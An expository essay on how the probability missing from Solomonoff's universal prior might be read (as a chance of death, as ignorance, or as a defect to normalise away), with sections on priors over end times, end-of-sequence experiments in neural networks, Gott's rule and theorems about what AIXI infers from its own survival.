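Sterkenburg shows that programs with loss are also useful, because they allow a class of predictors to contain a mixture that covers the whole class. Suppose a computer could list every program that takes a whole number and always returns another. Define a new program that, given the number n, runs the nth program on the list with input n and adds 1 to the result. The new program always returns a number but differs from every program on the list, so the list was incomplete. The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that sometimes return nothing, because adding 1 to a missing result gives no result either. Similarly, no computable mixture can cover every computable predictor that always continues. But if the class also includes predictors that may stop, and their probabilities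 need only be approximated from below by some procedure, then it contains mixtures that cover every member, including themselves. The universal prior is one of these mixtures.

A definition can exclude programs that no algorithm can identify. One example is a *measure mixture* due to Péter Gács, which Leike and Hutter study. For each string x, it takes the limit of the total probability of all continuations of length n as n grows. Any program that stops printing eventually drops out of the total. In Wyeth and Hutter's example with an even chance of receiving nothing, the limit leaves half the weight, all of it on the endless fair coin. For the coin with hazard 0.1, the limit is zero because the total shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with every step.

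The measure mixture is harder to compute than the universal prior. A computer can approximate the universal prior by running all programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with x, so the estimate only rises towards the true value. Leike and Hutter prove that the measure mixture is not even *limit computable*, meaning that no program can produce estimates that converge to the true value for every string.

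### What the missing probability means

Suppose that after some string of data, the universal prior gives probability 0.5 to a 1 and 0.3 to a 0. Researchers disagree about what the remaining 0.2 means. It could be the probability the observer assigns to its stream being about to stop, a sign that the observer doesn't know what comes next, or an error to correct.

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Next symbol is 1 | Next symbol is 0 | Stream stops |
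|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of death | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ignorance | between 0.5 and 0.7 | between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Normalisation | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

In *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, the philosopher Douglas Campbell asks whether the property is a "feature" or a "bug". Sterkenburg doubts that it needs an interpretation, and regards the semimeasure as primarily a formal device for obtaining a class with universal members. That may well be why the theory allows probability to go missing, but anyone who uses the predictions still has to decide what to do with the missing 0.2.

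### A belief in one's own death

Martin and colleagues interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability of its own death, an estimate that changes as the agent survives. They argue for this partly by taking the model literally. If a hypothesis is a process that generates the agent's data, then when the process stops producing data, the agent receives no more percepts and so can't act. Sterkenburg likewise says the universal prior is most naturally understood as assuming that some machine with random input generates the data, and he notes that such a machine may at some point stop producing outcomes.

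A shortfall in an agent's predictions and an explicit death state look like different models of death, but they lead to the same behaviour. Martin and colleagues argue that this agreement should make us more confident that the models capture something general. They also note that the shortfall alone lets an agent reason effectively about death, without any explicit representation of it.

These arguments show that a semimeasure *can* represent an observer's chance of dying, but not that the loss in the universal prior is a sensible estimate of that chance. Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. Wyeth goes further in the informal post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, calling the interpretation "flawed in both directions".

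One flaw is that the loss can be large where nothing threatens the observer. According to the post, the sequence is likely to end after strings with short descriptions. An observer might be destroyed after one of these strings, but many others are harmless. For example, a short program can print a long run of 0s whose length is a round number and then stop, although such a run is no danger to a robot.

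The other flaw is that an observer can expect to die without expecting its data to end. AIXI's model places the agent outside the world it predicts, so destroying the agent's hardware needn't interrupt the sequence. The agent might predict that its camera will go black and its actions will have no further effect. If the model counts a blank as an observation, this is an endless stream of blanks, and predicting it requires no loss.

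Sterkenburg has a different objection to the idea that the missing probability represents something like the end of the universe. Advocates of Solomonoff induction say it is general because they can encode any prediction problem in binary. If so, he asks, why not encode the end in the binary sequence too?

In the two-bit code, a program that prints 11 11 10 and then 0s forever represents death after three observations, with no loss. If we apply the universal prior to streams in this code, there will still be a loss, because other programs stop printing partway through. But that loss isn't needed to represent death, since the code already does so. A defender of Martin and colleagues could reply that the usual streams have no such code, so only loss can represent a belief in a true end, as opposed to endless blanks. This is a fair reply and supports using loss to represent mortality, but it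 doesn't show that 0.2 is the right amount.

### Ignorance about what comes next

Wyeth and Hutter argue that treating the loss as total ignorance is just as natural. In this view, a program that prints 110 and stops makes three predictions and then no more. Its failure to predict the fourth observation is no reason to think that one won't arrive.

To express this, they use a set of probability measures instead of a single one. The set, called the *core* of the semimeasure, contains every probability measure on infinite sequences that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Informally, each measure in the core is one way of distributing the probability lost at each string x among the infinite sequences that begin with x.

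We can work out the core for the coin with hazard 0.1 if we ignore that its loss came from a hazard. The semimeasure gives a first 1 a probability of 0.45, and any share of the 0.1 missing at the start could go to a 1, so the probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55. For two 1s in a row, the lower limit is 0.2025. The upper limit adds the 0.1 missing at the start and the 0.045 missing after the first 1, which makes 0.3475.

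The range widens relative to the lower limit as the string gets longer. If all the loss along a run of 1s goes to the endless sequence of 1s, that sequence gets 0.1 + 0.045 + 0.02025 + …, or about 0.18. So once we no longer treat the loss as stopping, the semimeasure for a coin that is certain to stop is compatible with an 18% chance of an endless run of 1s.

The best argument for this interpretation is that it describes what a silent program provides. Wyeth points out in the post that any practical approximation of the universal prior will have an additional gap, from programs that haven't had time to print their next bit. Nobody would take a slow calculation as evidence that the observer is about to die. Since no general method can distinguish a slow program from one that has stopped for good, it seems reasonable to treat both as making no prediction.

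Sets of probability measures also suit cases where none of the available hypotheses is true, which Solomonoff induction may well face. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a future by its worst expected value over the core, and they show that under suitable conditions a computer can approximate this value from below. This approximation can fail if the loss is interpreted as a chance of death and finite lives receive arbitrary values, because a computer can't in general approximate from below the probability of stopping at an exact point.

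Wyeth and Hutter concede, however, that ignorance doesn't justify assuming the worst, and the core alone does not determine which probability in the range the observer should use. A more basic problem for a mortal observer is that every measure in the core is a measure on infinite sequences. An observer that adopts this view is unsure how its stream will continue but is certain, as before, that it will never end. To express a belief in its own end, it would have to put the end symbol back among the possible continuations.

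### A defect to remove

In 1978 Solomonoff proposed normalising the universal prior. *The probability of "undefined" (non-converging) output in generating the universal probability distribution* (2008) describes the procedure as feeding the machine random bits until its output matches the data, then continuing until it prints a 0 or a 1. The relative probabilities of the two outcomes give the prediction, and cases in which the machine never prints another symbol don't count.

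The case for normalising is that it doesn't reduce predictive accuracy. It keeps the ratio between the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 at each step, and it never lowers the probability of any string. The universal prior's guarantees depend on every hypothesis getting a minimum share of probability, so raising its probabilities can't invalidate them. Leike and Hutter conclude that the normalised version predicts just as well.

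The normalised prior predicts better than the original in at least one setting. Wyeth's post cites a result about sequences in which only some bits follow a pattern, for example when every second bit repeats the one before it and an adversary chooses the rest. The normalised prior can learn to predict the bits that follow the pattern, which the original can fail to do. Wyeth takes this as evidence that the missing probability is unallocated rather than a real expectation that the sequence will end.

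Normalising again weakens computability. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* explains that the normalised prior remains approximable, but its estimates no longer only rise. The paper recommends the original prior for algorithmic questions and the normalised one for questions about random processes. Sterkenburg asks why a theorist who accepts this weaker kind of computability wouldn't simply average over all the measures that have it.

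Different ways of removing the loss also give different predictions. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, the stream has a 0.5 chance of stopping at every step, and any symbol that arrives has a 0.9 chance of being a 1. Under the second, the stream never stops, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. The average of the two gives a first 1 a probability of 0.475 and a first 0 a probability of 0.275, with 0.25 missing.

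| Method | Probability that the first symbol is 1 |
|---|---|
| Normalise the average, as Solomonoff does | 0.633 |
| Normalise each hypothesis, then average | 0.700 |
| Keep only streams that never stop, then normalise | 0.500 |

Solomonoff's method gives less weight to the first hypothesis, because that hypothesis is less likely to produce a symbol at all. Normalising each hypothesis separately, which Wyeth's post suggests might be more natural, ignores this difference. Gács's measure mixture followed by normalisation excludes the first hypothesis entirely, because under it the stream is certain to stop. This example supports Wyeth and Hutter's statement that there does not seem to be a canonical way to redistribute the missing probability.

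If the loss is a real hazard, normalisation throws away information that a mortal observer needs.

 

Nobody has shown that the probability missing from the universal prior measures a hazard, so the observer can normalise first and then add a hazard it has independent grounds for. In the case with 0.2 missing, an observer that puts its chance of stopping at 0.01 would assign a probability of about 0.619 to a 1 and about 0.371 to a 0. The 0.01 is an explicit claim about the observer's survival, which others can dispute, and it doesn't depend on how many short programs stop printing.

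## What does it cost to predict when the stream will stop?

An observer that puts its chance of stopping at a given step at 0.01 has set the hazard for that step only. A full finite-stream model needs a hazard for every step, or equivalently a probability for every possible end time. No ordinary probability distribution treats all end times alike, though an observer that knows nothing about its own end might want one that does.

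### Why no prior is neutral between end times

Whole-number end times can't all have the same probability, because their probabilities must add up to 1. If each had a probability of one in a billion, the first two billion would add up to 2. Any smaller positive probability would also give a total above 1 once enough end times were included, and a probability of 0 for each would give a total of 0.

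Assigning the same probability to every doubling of the end time also fails. An end time between 1,000 and 2,000 would be as probable as one between 2,000 and 4,000, and so on. There are infinitely many doublings, so their probabilities can't add up to 1.

A theorist could drop the axiom that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive cases add up to the probability of the whole. That would allow a uniform distribution over end times, but each single end time would have probability 0. The observer would then assign probability 1 to outliving any given number of steps, and all its hazards would be 0. It would make the same predictions as an observer with an endless stream, even though it was certain that its own stream was finite.

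A prior over end times can be uniform only if somebody chooses an upper limit N, and the observer is then certain to stop by step N. Without a limit, the probabilities must shrink towards zero, because at most 1,000 end times can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Every prior therefore favours some end times over others.

### Codes for whole numbers

We can choose a prior by choosing a code. If the code describes a number in k bits, we give that number the probability 2^−k, which is the chance that k fair coin flips produce its codeword. The code must be *self-delimiting*, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so that these probabilities sum to at most 1.

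Ordinary binary notation is not self-delimiting. In binary, 1,000,000 is 11110100001001000000, which has 20 digits, but the first ten digits are also the number 976. Someone reading the bits one at a time couldn't tell where the number ends.

The Elias delta code, which Peter Elias published in 1975, solves this by stating the number of digits first. For 1,000,000 it works as follows:

- The number has 20 binary digits, and 20 is itself 10100 in binary, which has five digits.
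- Four 0s come first. They show that the next number has five digits, one more than the count of 0s.
- Then comes 10100, which shows that the final number has 20 digits.
- The 20 digits follow without the first, which is always a 1, so they take up 19 bits.

The total is 4 + 5 + 19, or 28 bits. If everyone knew that the end time was below 2^20, 20 bits would be enough, so having no upper limit adds eight bits.

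At one observation per second, an 80-year life contains 2,524,608,000 observations. This number has 32 binary digits, and 32 itself has six, so specifying the last second of the life takes 5 + 6 + 31 = 42 bits.

| End time | Bits in Elias delta | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 in 256 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | 1 in 268 million |
| 2,524,608,000 | 42 | 1 in 4.4 trillion |

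This prior is absurd as a forecast of anyone's life, since it gives an even chance of stopping after one observation. (The code starts at 1. We could code the end time plus one to allow for an observer that receives nothing.) We could make later end times more probable, but only by making other end times less probable, and the probability would still have to approach zero for sufficiently late end times.

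### Exact end times and constant hazards

We can turn the hypothesis that the stream is a fair coin that never stops into a finite-stream hypothesis by adding an exact end time. "A fair coin for exactly 1,000,000 tosses" needs about 28 more bits than the endless version, if we use Elias delta and ignore the few bits for the instruction to stop. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight in the universal prior, so the finite version has about 1/268,000,000 of the endless version's weight. The finite version loses no more weight if its end time is right, but it is ruled out if observation 1,000,001 arrives.

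Alternatively, we can add a hazard of one in a million at every step. We can describe this hazard in 9 bits by rounding it to 2^−20 and encoding the exponent, 20, in Elias delta. But the hypothesis now also has a log loss of −log₂(0.999999), or about 0.0000014 bits, each time an observation arrives. Over the first million steps this adds up to about 1.4 bits. When the stream stops, the loss is −log₂(0.000001), or about 20 bits.

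| Hypothesis about the end | Extra description | Loss over 1,000,000 observations | Loss when the stream then stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after exactly 1,000,000 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Hazard of 2^−20 at every step | 9 | 1.4 | 20 | 30.4 |
| Never stops | 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The 20 bits apply only once the observer is no longer there to use the model, so only somebody else, such as the robot's owner, can add them to the score. While the observer is still receiving data, the hazard hypothesis is only 10.4 bits behind the endless one, and the hypothesis that specifies the exact end time is 28 bits behind. The endless hypothesis is ahead of both on any record an observer can hold.

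The two finite totals are close for a reason. A hazard, together with the bits of loss it leaves, amounts to a description of the end time. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, states the general rule. If a computable distribution μ gives the end time n the probability μ(n), then

K(n) ≤ K(μ) − log₂ μ(n) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or μ. He also gives a limit in the other direction. If the end time really does come from μ, the chance that K(n) is more than k bits below −log₂ μ(n) is less than 2^−k. So if the hazard really is one in a million at every step, there is less than a 1 in 1,024 chance that some program describes the end time in 10 bits fewer than the hazard hypothesis loses on it. Naming exact end times can't save much, except by luck.

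In practice the observer doesn't know its end time, so it would have to keep the whole list of exact end times and drop each one once it has passed. The list then behaves like a model with a changing hazard. Under the Elias delta prior, the chance of receiving at least 1,000,000 observations is about 5.3%, so predicting that the stream will get that far takes 4.2 bits. The hazard at that point is about one in 14 million, so predicting that the stream will stop there takes another 23.8 bits, which again brings the total to 28 bits.

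### The price of a wrong hazard

A constant hazard of one in a million implies an average life of about a million observations, or 12 days at one per second. If the observer lives for 80 years, the model loses about 3,640 bits before the end. The best constant hazard for that life, about one in 2.5 billion, loses 1.4 bits before the end and 31 at the end.

Setting the hazard too low causes a much smaller loss. With a hazard of one in a trillion, the same observer loses less than 0.004 bits during its 80 years and about 40 bits at the end. Because nearly all of the loss comes at the last step, an observer that wants the best score on its own lifetime should set the hazard as low as possible, ideally to zero. Any case for a positive hazard has to come from something other than the observer's own predictive record, such as a decision that depends on how long the observer will last.

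### Finished strings and beginnings

A universal prior uses the shortest program for each object instead of a fixed code such as the Elias delta code. Gács defines its two versions, which treat the end of a string differently.

The prior over *finished strings* gives a string x the probability 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x and halts. The outcomes are complete strings, so 111 and 1111 are mutually exclusive, and the probabilities of all finite strings sum to at most 1. The prior over *beginnings* is the universal prior M from the earlier sections, where M(x) is the probability that the outcome starts with x.

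A run of n ones shows the difference. Adding a fixed number of bits turns a program that outputs n into one that prints n ones and halts, and the reverse conversion also takes only a fixed number of extra bits. The prior over finished strings therefore gives the run a probability of roughly 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. These probabilities have a finite sum over all n, so they tend to zero as n grows.

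The prior over beginnings, M, doesn't tend to zero as a run of 1s gets longer. For any computable hypothesis, M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Solomonoff's error bound rests on this inequality, which Sterkenburg (2018) calls the crucial property of M in *Universal Prediction*. The hypothesis of endless 1s gives every run of 1s probability 1, so M gives every such run at least that fixed fraction. If a 20-bit program prints 1s forever on the chosen computer, the probability of the run never falls below about one in a million.

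M can't increase as the run of 1s gets longer, and it can't fall below this floor, so the ratio of each value to the one before must approach 1. That ratio is the probability M gives to another 1, so an observer that uses M and sees only 1s approaches certainty that the next symbol will be a 1. The missing probability along the run also shrinks towards zero.

An observer that has received 1, 1, 1 knows that its stream begins with 111, and M assigns a probability to that event. The prior over finished strings instead assigns a probability to 111 being the whole stream. To predict with this prior, we have to add up the probabilities of all the finished strings that begin with 111. Doing this for every string x gives a new semimeasure, under which every stream stops and the loss at x is exactly 2^−K(x).

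The sum over finished strings that begin with n ones also tends to zero as n grows, so if a model assumes that every stream stops, its log loss on an endless run of 1s grows without limit. But the loss grows very slowly. The number 10^100 has a short description: its exponent takes 11 bits in Elias delta, and the instruction to raise 10 to that power adds a fixed number of bits. The finished string of 10^100 ones therefore has a fairly high probability. Because that string begins with every shorter run of ones, the log loss on a run of n ones is at most 11 bits plus a constant for any n up to 10^100. A model that is certain the stream will stop can therefore predict well for longer than any observer could need.

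### Round numbers as end times

The prior over finished strings also gives a higher probability to stopping at some large numbers than at their neighbours, because those numbers have much shorter descriptions.

One such number is 2^20, which is 1,048,576. A program can store the exponent in 9 bits, and if the instruction to raise 2 to that power takes 5 bits, the whole program takes 14. Most numbers of similar size need longer programs. There are 1,048,576 numbers with as many binary digits as 2^20, but fewer than 65,536 programs are shorter than 16 bits, so at least 15 out of 16 of these numbers need 16 bits or more.

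The 5-bit length of the instruction is an assumption, and on some computers the instruction would be long enough to cancel the advantage for a number this small. Its length hardly matters for larger numbers. The exponent of 2^1000 takes 16 bits, while at least 15 out of 16 numbers of that size need 996 bits or more. The length of an Elias delta code, by contrast, depends only on the number's size, so 2^20 takes 29 bits, one more than 1,000,000.

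An observer that took this prior as a forecast would assign a higher hazard to step 2^20 than to the steps on either side. When that step comes depends on how the designer divides up time, which doesn't affect the danger to the robot. With one observation per second, it comes after 12 days. With one observation per frame from a camera that takes 60 frames a second, it comes after less than five hours.

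The preference for simple stopping times has some justification, because people do switch machines off after a round number of steps, and a prior that gave such numbers no special weight would be slow to anticipate this. Wear, accidents and disease give no such reason to favour simple times. If the hazard is constant, Gács's second inequality implies that the stream will rarely stop at one of the exceptionally simple times. An observer can't learn this by trial and error, because its stream stops only once.

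### Programs that fall silent

The probability of a finished run differs from the semimeasure loss of M at the same run. Both concern streams of exactly n ones, but M's loss also includes the programs that stop printing without halting.

The difference can be very large. For example, a program could run all programs of up to 1,000 bits side by side and print a 1 each time one of them halts. There are finitely many such programs, so eventually the last one that will ever halt does so. After that, the main program keeps running the rest forever but prints nothing more. Its output is n ones, where n is the number of those programs that halt. The main program is short because it contains only a fixed set of instructions and the number 1,000, which takes 16 bits to specify.

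A program that prints the same run and then *halts* must be nearly 1,000 bits long. Anyone who knew n could run all the programs of up to 1,000 bits until n of them had halted, and would then know that the rest never halt. They could list everything the halted programs printed and pick the first string that is not on the list. No program of up to 1,000 bits prints that string and halts, so n can't have a description much shorter than 1,000 bits.

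The loss of M at this run is therefore at least 2^−16 times a constant, while the prior over finished strings gives the run a probability of about 2^−1000. A theorist who wants a prior over end times has to specify which of these two quantities they mean.

### An experiment with neural networks

So far, predicting the end has cost bits and nothing else, because an ideal reasoner can add a hazard to its model without damaging its other forecasts. A learner with limited capacity might also get worse at predicting the content of the stream. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, tested this with neural networks. (EOS, short for "end of sequence", is the usual name for the end symbol in language modelling.)

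The researchers trained some networks on strings followed by an end symbol, so these networks had to learn when to predict the end. They trained other networks on strings without an end symbol. They then tested both kinds of network on strings longer than any in the training data.

The simplest task used strings of nested brackets of two types, such as ( [ ] ), with a limit on nesting depth. To close a bracket correctly, a network must keep track of the type of the most recent bracket still open. The test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings. A prediction counted as correct if the network gave the right closing bracket more than 80% of the probability it gave to all closing brackets. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over different distances between the opening and closing brackets, and the figures are medians of five training runs.

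| Nesting limit | Length in training | Length in the test | Score with end symbol | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

All the networks closed brackets perfectly at the training lengths, so the difference appeared only on longer strings. But the design made length an unusually strong cue, because the training set contained only long strings. The networks never saw an end symbol early in a string, even where all the brackets were closed.

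In the second task, networks translated commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. In testing, the researchers blocked the end symbol and cut off the output at the correct length, so that only the content counted. After training on outputs of up to 22 actions, LSTMs (networks that read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal state) got 18% of the longer outputs right if they had trained with the end symbol and 61% if they had trained without it. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, got 53% and 58%. The gap varied with the length limit in training, and at a limit of 25, transformers trained with the end symbol did slightly better, at 69% against 67%.

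The advantage largely disappeared in the third task, translation from German to English. On longer sentences, the networks without the end symbol scored between 0.22 points lower and 1.32 points higher than those with it, with scores running from about 5 to 20. Newman and colleagues suggest that ordinary sentences contain other clues to their length, which both kinds of network pick up.

In the bracket task, the internal states of the LSTMs with the end symbol drifted steadily with position in the string. Beyond the training lengths, these states moved outside the range in which the network worked properly. In the command task, once a network gave the end symbol the highest probability, its state stayed in the same region, and the network tended to repeat its last action or print unrelated ones.

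If a network is trained without the end symbol, another method is needed to determine where its output ends, a drawback that Newman and colleagues acknowledge. For the bracket task, they trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal state whether the string could end there. On the long strings, it was right at least 92% of the time for networks trained without the end symbol and at least 90% of the time for those trained with it. A learner can thus learn the content first and the end afterwards, at least in a task where the content determines where an end is possible. The researchers found no equally simple solution for the other two tasks.

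The networks also had an advantage over a mortal observer because their training data included the ends of thousands of other strings, whereas an observer's own record never includes its end.

### Length generalisation since 2020

Later research has found other reasons why networks fail on long strings. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) attribute the failure of recurrent models to internal states that never occurred in training. This fits the drift that Newman and colleagues saw, but the proposed cause is that training covered too narrow a range of states, for whatever reason. One remedy is to start each training string from the network's final state on a different string. With 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, such methods extended the usable length from about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of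 words) to 128,000.

Too much training on short strings can also make a model worse at handling long ones. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that transformers trained with a standard recipe handled long inputs best after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, substantially reduced this decline.

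*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that, for an idealised class of transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can compute a training length that guarantees correct answers on all longer strings. Such a length exists for transformers that calculate with a fixed number of digits, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the rule to be learned. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) finds that lengthening the training strings can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. These results make it unlikely that removing the end symbol alone would solve the general problem.

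Systems that learn when to stop can still stop at the wrong point. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, reviews evidence of translation systems stopping too early and captioning systems continuing after they have covered everything relevant.

The internal states of networks trained with an end symbol contain information about how much output remains. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) uses these states to estimate the number of tokens left in an answer, in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For one model's answers to school mathematics problems, the average error was 37 tokens, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. In another model, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model printed "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction.

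In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small recurrent networks to copy a string two, three or four times and then stop. When he altered a network's internal state between two copies, it stopped one copy early, with the rest of its output correct, in 94.4% of new cases. All his networks had learned to predict the end symbol. Without matching networks that had not learned this, his experiment can show how a network keeps count, but not how much counting reduces its accuracy on longer strings.

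## What evidence can an observer have about its own end?

An observer's record contains evidence about when its end might come, though it never includes the end itself. The observer knows how long it has lasted. It may have seen similar beings die, and it may know something about the body or machine that supplies its observations.

### Surviving a constant hazard

Suppose an observer believes that its hazard is the same at every step but has no idea how high it is. It starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the hazard is h, the chance of surviving n steps is (1 − h)^n. Averaged over all values of h, this is 1/(n + 1), and the average chance of surviving n + m steps is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that an observer with n observations will receive at least m more:

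(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

For m = 1 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of stopping at the next step is 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, applied to a record in which every trial was a success.

Under this rule, a new observer has a 1 in 2 chance of stopping before its first observation. After 98 observations, its hazard, the chance that it stops before the next one, is 1 in 100. The hazards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, so the observer is certain to stop eventually, although its average end time is infinite.

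A 30-year-old has lived through about 10,957 days, so the rule puts the chance of dying tomorrow at about 1 in 11,000. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates from 2023, gives a 30-year-old man a 0.002085 chance of dying within a year and a woman a 0.000878 chance. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 1 in 175,000 per day for the man and 1 in 416,000 for the woman. The rule therefore overstates the chance of dying tomorrow by a factor of about 16 for the man and 38 for the woman.

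Over longer periods the rule errs in the other direction:

| Chance that a 30-year-old reaches age | Rule | Men in the life table | Women in the life table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 96.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 50% | 87% | 92% |
| 90 | 33% | 20% | 31% |
| 100 | 30% | 1% | 3% |

Counting in years instead of days hardly changes the rule's results. The chance of dying within the next year is 3.1% or 3.2%, depending on the unit. The problem is that the rule assumes a constant hazard, so an observer using it lowers its estimate of the hazard as it ages, whereas the real hazard for adults rises. The rule overestimates the chance of dying within the next year until about age 65 for men and 70 for women, and underestimates it after that.

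Thirty years of survival can't reveal this mistake, because the observer's record is the same whether its hazard is constant or will increase tenfold at 60.

### Gott's rule

For a long life, the chance of lasting a further time F after reaching age A is very nearly A/(A + F). The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning hazards. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a 2000 critique by the physicist Carlton Caves, retells Gott's account of thinking of it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old.

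Gott reasoned that nothing made the time of his visit special, so there was an even chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's existence. The Wall's future would be three times as long as its past if he was at the start of that middle half, and one third as long if he was at the end. He concluded that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

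The argument requires no knowledge of walls or politics, so Gott applied it widely. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, and at 95% confidence, the rule gives our species between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

In a follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves argues that Gott's principle about special times doesn't support any prediction based on a phenomenon's present age. For example, suppose every wall lasts either 10 or 40 years, and a visitor comes at a random time during a wall's existence. Before learning the wall's age, the visitor has an even chance of having come during the middle half of its existence. If the visitor then learns that the wall is eight years old, it will stand for either two more years or 32, and both values lie outside Gott's range. The rule is therefore wrong for every visit to an eight-year-old wall, even though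 it is right for half of all visits.

To predict from the age, the visitor needs a prior over total durations. Gott also offered a Bayesian derivation, which Caves says Gott adopted from one of his critics. In the usual version, the prior makes every doubling of the total duration equally probable, and the visit comes at a random time. These assumptions give Gott's formula, but no prior can make every doubling equally probable, and few people know so little about what they are looking at. For example, the formula gives an 80-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 160.

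The hazard calculation produces the same numbers from assumptions that are easier to check. The rule doesn't apply to people, because human hazards rise with age. The rule is easier to defend for an observer that knows only its own age, but the result still depends on the uniform prior.

### Why survival favours the hypothesis without risk

Martin and colleagues treat missing probability as a chance of death and prove three theorems about what AIXI learns by surviving. They compare a risky version of the agent's environment, which can stop sending percepts, with its normalisation, a safe version that keeps the percepts' relative probabilities but never stops sending them.

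Their ninth theorem shows that if an agent's true environment is safe and computable, the agent's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero over time.

The tenth covers an agent in the risky version. The ratio of its belief in the risky version to its belief in the safe one never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step at which it could have died. If the chance of dying at such a step is 0.1, each survival multiplies the ratio by 0.9. Only the agent's own death could be evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because the agent experiences only histories in which it is still alive.

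The eleventh theorem shows that if the risky environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying along its actual history again tends to zero, whatever the true hazard is.

The more danger an agent survives, the safer it believes it is. Martin and colleagues call this counterintuitive. We can test whether it is a flaw in Bayesian reasoning with 2,000 observers. Half face a hazard of 0.1 at every step, and the rest face none. Each observer knows these proportions but not its own group.

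| Steps survived | Risky observers left | Safe observers left | A survivor's belief that it is risky | Predicted hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 349 | 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 122 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

After 20 survivals, an observer assigns a probability of 0.9^20/(0.9^20 + 1), or about 0.11, to being risky. Of the 1,122 survivors, 122 are risky, which is also a share of about 0.11. About 12 of the 1,122 will stop at the next step, as the predicted hazard of 0.011 implies. The beliefs are right on average, although each of the 122 risky survivors underestimates its own hazard by a factor of nine.

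Few risky observers survive long enough to be badly misled. Of the 1,000 risky observers, 878 stop before completing 20 steps. A risky observer must survive 66 steps for its survival to shift the odds by a factor of 1,000 towards safety, and its chance of doing so is about 1 in 1,000. The same holds for any known hazard, because survival multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by the probability of surviving that long under it.

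The average is right only because the observers' prior matched the real proportions. If all 2,000 had faced the hazard of 0.1 but still started from even odds, 243 would have survived 20 steps, and each would have given the true hazard a probability of only 0.11. An observer can update correctly on survival and still have a badly wrong prior, and AIXI's prior comes from program lengths, not from the proportions of safe and dangerous worlds.

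### The limit theorem for an observer that is sure to die

By the eleventh theorem, the estimated hazard tends to zero "with probability 1" as the number of steps grows to infinity. An observer with a hazard of 0.1 at every step has zero probability of surviving forever, so we need to ask what the theorem implies for such an observer.

The proof takes the squared gap between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe environment at each step, weights it by the true probability of the preceding history, and shows that the weighted gaps have a finite sum. But with a hazard of 0.1 per step, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. Since no squared gap can exceed 2, the sum would be at most 20 even if the agent never learned anything. The conclusion holds with probability 1 only because every endless history has probability 0, including those in which the agent keeps predicting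 that it might die.

If the agent has some chance of living forever, the theorem has more content, but it no longer describes a mistake. Except on a set of histories with probability 0, the hazards along an endless life have a finite sum, so they tend to zero. An agent whose estimate also tends to zero is then correct. The probability that an agent lives forever in constant danger while believing itself safe is therefore 0.

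The proof contains a more useful result for mortal agents. By Solomonoff's error bound, the weighted sum is also finite when the histories come from the safe environment. If the hazard is the same after every history, the agents that survive any given number of steps have the same distribution of data as agents in the safe environment, so the bound applies to them too. An agent that survives long enough will expect to keep living, though a short-lived one may die long before it forms that expectation.

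### Actions the agent has never tried

An agent that is certain it will go on living may still believe that it could die. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, one always safe and the other a jump off a cliff that leads to certain death. AIXI never jumps, so the version of the environment where the jump is deadly and the version where it is safe make the same predictions about what AIXI experiences. Surviving therefore doesn't shift its belief towards either version, and it continues to think that the cliff might kill it. It would have to take risks and survive them to become sure that it is immortal.

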